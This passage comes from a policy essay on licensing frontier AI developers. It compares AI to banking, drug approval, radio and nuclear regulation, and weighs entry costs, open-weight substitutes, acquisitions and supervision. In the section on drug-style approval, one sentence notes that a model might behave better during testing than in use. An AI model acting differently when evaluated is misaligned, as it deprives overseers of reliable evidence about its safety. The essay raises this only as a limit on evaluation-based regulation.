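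A new frontier developer has to match this year's leaders, whose costs have been rising, so falling prices for AI do not necessarily make entry cheaper. The cost of training a model of a fixed ability does fall. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, cite a 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019 in the cost of training an image classifier to the same standard. They also estimated that anyone could train Falcon, then one of the best open language models, for less than $1 million. When rivals cut the price of using their finished models, a newcomer earns less from each customer and still has to pay for training. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026.

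### The grounds for refusal

The strictest licensing systems covered here used needs tests, which require an applicant to show that the market needs another firm. Under such a test, the Civil Aeronautics Board admitted no new trunk airlines in forty years. The published proposals for AI all describe standards tests, which require only that an applicant meet set standards, so the airline case is a poor match for them. The federal framework of August 2026 is unpublished, so nobody outside government can tell whether the same is true of it.

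Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, expects AI licences to exclude competitors. In *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024), he draws on his experience overseeing more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. Broadcasters were supposed to offer diverse voices and fair coverage in return for their licences. Over time, he writes, the industry got these duties weakened or removed, while the licences continued to protect its business. He prefers a new agency that would set standards of behaviour for every AI provider, large or small.

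The number of radio licences, however, has a physical limit, because two nearby stations cannot use the same frequency without interfering with each other. Wheeler notes that AI models are not scarce in this way. His experience is therefore better evidence that licence holders can gradually weaken their obligations than that an AI licence would keep other firms out.

A government that wanted few developers for safety reasons would need something like a quota, because under a standards test it would have to admit every company that passed. In a fast-growing market, even a generous quota would soon become restrictive. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. If total spending on AI grew twelvefold and the cost of entry stayed the same, the formula would allow about three and a half times as many firms. Under a quota, the existing firms would share all the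 extra profit. In reality the cost of entry has risen too, which may be why so few companies have joined the leaders.

### Rival licensors

The states and the federal government could compete for banks because a banker could take a charter from either and serve the same town. Whether AI developers could also get licensors to compete for them would depend on which activity required a license.

A licence to sell a model to Americans would resemble drug approval, because a company would need it wherever it built the model. A licence to train a model would be easier to avoid, because the developer could train in another country. Carpenter and Ezell warn that countries whose rules cost less to follow might attract laboratories and data centres. In that case, a strict training licence would move some developers abroad without reducing their number worldwide. Founders of national banks could similarly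 avoid a higher capital requirement by choosing a smaller town nearby.

Competition between countries does not always lower standards. European drug regulators long accepted cheaper trials and summaries of data where the FDA wanted full reports. They then moved towards American practice, and many observers now consider them stricter than the FDA. But each drug regulator controls access to its own patients, so it has less to lose from being strict than a state that hopes to attract banks. The European experience is therefore more relevant to a licence to sell AI than to a licence to train it.

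### Substitutes without a licence

Under Wheeler, the FCC shut down pirate radio stations, including one that consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He predicts "pirate AI" based on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run and modify. Such a model can spread across the world in a day, far beyond the neighbourhood that a pirate station reaches. The best open-weight models are also fairly close to the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored about as well on tests of hacking ability in October 2026 as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

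Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so it would become harder if governments let developers release their best models only to approved partners.

Money market funds weakened local banks' protected markets in a similar way. For AI, substitutes would reduce the number of licensed firms while raising the total number of suppliers. If a quarter of customers' spending went to unlicensed or foreign services, the remaining market would, under the formula, have room for 13% fewer licensed developers. Counting only licence holders would then make the industry look more concentrated than it is. The comparison with banking is strong for AI capabilities that are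 at least six months old and much weaker for the newest ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that substitutes make licensing pointless, because malicious developers would ignore the law and catching them would require ever more intrusive surveillance of data centres as training became cheaper. They think licensing would gain a few years at most. Carpenter and Ezell are more hopeful about enforcement at the frontier, because the largest training runs need so much computing power that cloud companies or regulators could notice them.

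Both can be right, because a model at today's frontier will be much cheaper to copy later. If the cost of training to a given standard falls by about 42% a year, as it did for image classifiers, a model that costs $500 million to train now would cost about $10 million after seven years. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest a somewhat shorter delay, though training costs may be falling faster for language models than they did for image classifiers.

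Opponents of licensing argue both that nobody could enforce it and that it would concentrate the market in a handful of companies. These objections are hard to reconcile, since a law that anyone can ignore does not keep anyone out. Both could be true only if law-abiding companies give up while reckless ones carry on. That could well happen among small developers, but at the frontier the cost of training already excludes nearly every company that a licence might deter.

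### Buying entrants, or buying their work

Successful drug developers disappeared through mergers far more often than through bankruptcy, and mergers also accounted for most of the decline in the number of American banks since the 1980s. The clearest parallel in AI so far is Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's staff.

Acquisitions by incumbents matter more when entry is slow. In an invented example, a market starts with eight developers, one more enters each year, and incumbents buy one each year, so there are still eight after ten years. If a licence halves entry and the acquisitions continue, only three remain. If the government keeps the licence but blocks the acquisitions, there are 13. Incumbents would probably buy fewer companies if there were fewer to buy, so the real difference would be smaller. But merger policy could easily affect the number of developers more than the licence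 does.

A licensing law could require official consent before a licensed developer changes owners, as reactor licensing does. But Microsoft hired Inflection's team without buying the company, and a rule about ownership would not cover a similar deal unless it also applied to mass hiring.

Small drug companies survive costly approval partly by selling their discoveries to larger ones. Carpenter and Ezell note that the company that applies to the FDA need not be the one that discovered the drug. An AI start-up could likewise sell a training method, a dataset or a specialised model to a licensed developer.

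Two differences make this harder in AI. A patent protects a drug while its owner looks for a buyer, but ideas about training spread through publications and rumours, and rivals can learn a lot by studying a finished model. More of the spending also comes early in AI. In Comanor and Scherer's example, a drug company spends a fifth of its trial budget before it might sell, and the buyer pays for the expensive late trials. In AI, final training runs took only 10–23% of research computing at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, and most of the rest came earlier. A start-up can test one idea cheaply, but doing most of a frontier developer's work and leaving the final training run to a buyer would be expensive.

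A start-up can more easily build a product on a licensed developer's model than develop its own. If companies that did this needed no licence, thousands could operate alongside a few frontier developers. The number of AI companies would then grow much as the number of drug companies has. Most would depend on the frontier developers for their main input, whereas small drug companies supply the large ones.

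### Where drug-style approval fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's power to veto the firm's next step based on the results. It works for drugs because they meet several conditions that frontier AI does not yet meet.

A drug's maker cannot change the molecule after approval without making a different drug. An AI developer can retrain part of a model, connect it to new tools or let customers modify it, and each change can alter the risk. The regulator would have to decide which changes require a new approval. If minor updates counted, a company with one model might need dozens of approvals a year.

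Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. They have measured liver damage for decades, and trials with thousands of patients let them estimate how often it happens. For AI, nobody has an agreed list of possible disasters, let alone probabilities for them. Developers look for dangerous behaviour by attacking their own models. Carpenter and Ezell compare this practice to the stress tests that regulators gave financial institutions before 2008, which failed because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in use.

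Carpenter's earlier model of drug approval suggests that unreliable tests would put newcomers at a disadvantage. In that model, if a year of testing would halve the regulator's uncertainty, tests four times as noisy would take four years to do the same. An AI regulator could not wait that long, so it would probably rely more on what it already knew about the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with government testers for years, but a start-up would have no such record. The advantage that familiar companies have in drug approval could therefore be larger in AI.

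Some of the danger also arises before a model is ready for approval. A failed drug is usually harmless in storage, but a thief could copy an unreleased model and use it. Requiring approval only before sale would not prevent this.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation for AI. Drug regulation took decades to reach its present form. They expect regulators to learn what to test from lighter rules, such as mandatory reporting, but admit that learning by experience is risky if the first serious accident could be catastrophic.

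Approval regulation may depend on an industry having few firms, because a regulator can keep track of a few large companies more easily than hundreds of small ones. If governments find it easier to license industries that already have few firms, licensed industries will tend to be concentrated even where the licence had no effect. For example, if AI has three licensed developers in 2050, licensing might not be the reason, because three companies already led the field in 2026, before any such law existed.

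### Watching the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a law should apply to large developers as companies and not to particular models. It objects to rules based on the computing power used to train a model, mainly because that is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, was a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming because it spent longer working on each question. It is also unclear what to count, so a law would have to specify whether to include the computing power spent on a failed run that was restarted from an earlier point, or on generating training text with another model.

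One proposal compares AI developers to banks. A bank can become unsafe overnight if its internal controls fail, and an AI developer could similarly make a safe service dangerous through careless security or a bad update. A batch of pills, by contrast, does not become more dangerous when its maker changes management. The proposal's illustrative rule would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

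For newcomers, the threshold matters more than whether the rules apply to companies or to models. A start-up would have no extra duties until it was spending $1 billion a year on research, and even $50 million of annual compliance costs would then be only 5% of that budget. Some companies might split up to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could deal with this as they do in banking, by treating companies under common control as one.

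A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies below the threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to it. Z.ai spent $216 million on computing for research, far below the $1 billion threshold, although it has probably spent more since. Its latest model was only about half a year behind the frontier in hacking ability. A lower threshold would cover more such companies but also burden more newcomers.

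Ball and Ramakrishnan do not say how strict the rules should be, and mention options from public reporting to the constant oversight applied to nuclear plants. Peter Wills and others favour something close to bank supervision. Supervisors would have wide access to a developer's documents and staff, and would monitor the company continuously instead of waiting for each new model. They could also delay or reverse a release. Advocates argue that this suits AI because danger can arise between releases, particularly when a company uses its newest models internally to develop the next ones.

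Bank supervision takes a lot of staff. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. If an AI developer had to pay $6 million a year for a team of 20, the amount would be trivial for Anthropic, whose operating expenses were $17.5 billion in one quarter, but it would be 12% of the budget of a start-up that spent $50 million a year. Supervisors would therefore probably watch only the largest companies closely, as they do in banking.

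Supervision does not require a company to get permission before it starts, so it need not block entry by itself. But supervisors who work with the same few companies for years may come to see the industry as those companies do. Banking agencies try to limit this by moving staff between banks and making them wait before they take jobs in the industry. Carpenter's model predicts that even an honest regulator will prefer familiar companies, and these measures protect against that preference less well than against leniency.

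### Fewer firms and fewer risky models

People who want few developers for safety usually hope for fewer dangerous training runs and releases. Having fewer companies would not guarantee this, since one company can train many models. Suppose each risky run has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. If three developers make 20 such runs each, the chance of at least one disaster is about 5.8%. If ten developers make four each, it is about 3.9%. Counting released models could miss some risky runs, because companies also train models that they never release.

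In nuclear power, a few firms could supply many reactors. In 1981, four American vendors had 107 reactors on order or under construction. People living near a reactor had more reason to care about how many reactors there were, and how well utilities ran them, than about how many companies sold them.

Mergers can still reduce the number of separate attempts, as Comanor and Scherer feared would happen in drug research. A merged AI developer might drop one of two similar projects. But if the supply of advanced chips limits how much training the industry can do, the merged company may use the chips it saves for a different training run.

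Fewer rivals might also make each developer more careful. In the nineteenth-century towns where a higher capital requirement discouraged new banks, existing banks lent less and failed less often. That gives the safety argument some support, but those bankers risked their own capital, whereas most of the harm from an AI disaster could fall on other people.

Having few developers could also make each mistake more harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when thousands of applications depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that problems can spread inside a company, since a developer might use a flawed model to train later models or to guard its own computers, and that two models that are fairly safe separately might be dangerous together.

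A licence for each large training run, like the licence for each reactor, would limit the risky activity more directly than a licence for each company. If officials capped the number of these licences, the number of developers would depend on how they shared them out. Thirty licences a year could support three companies with ten runs each or fifteen with two each, and incumbents would have a strong reason to argue for the first arrangement.
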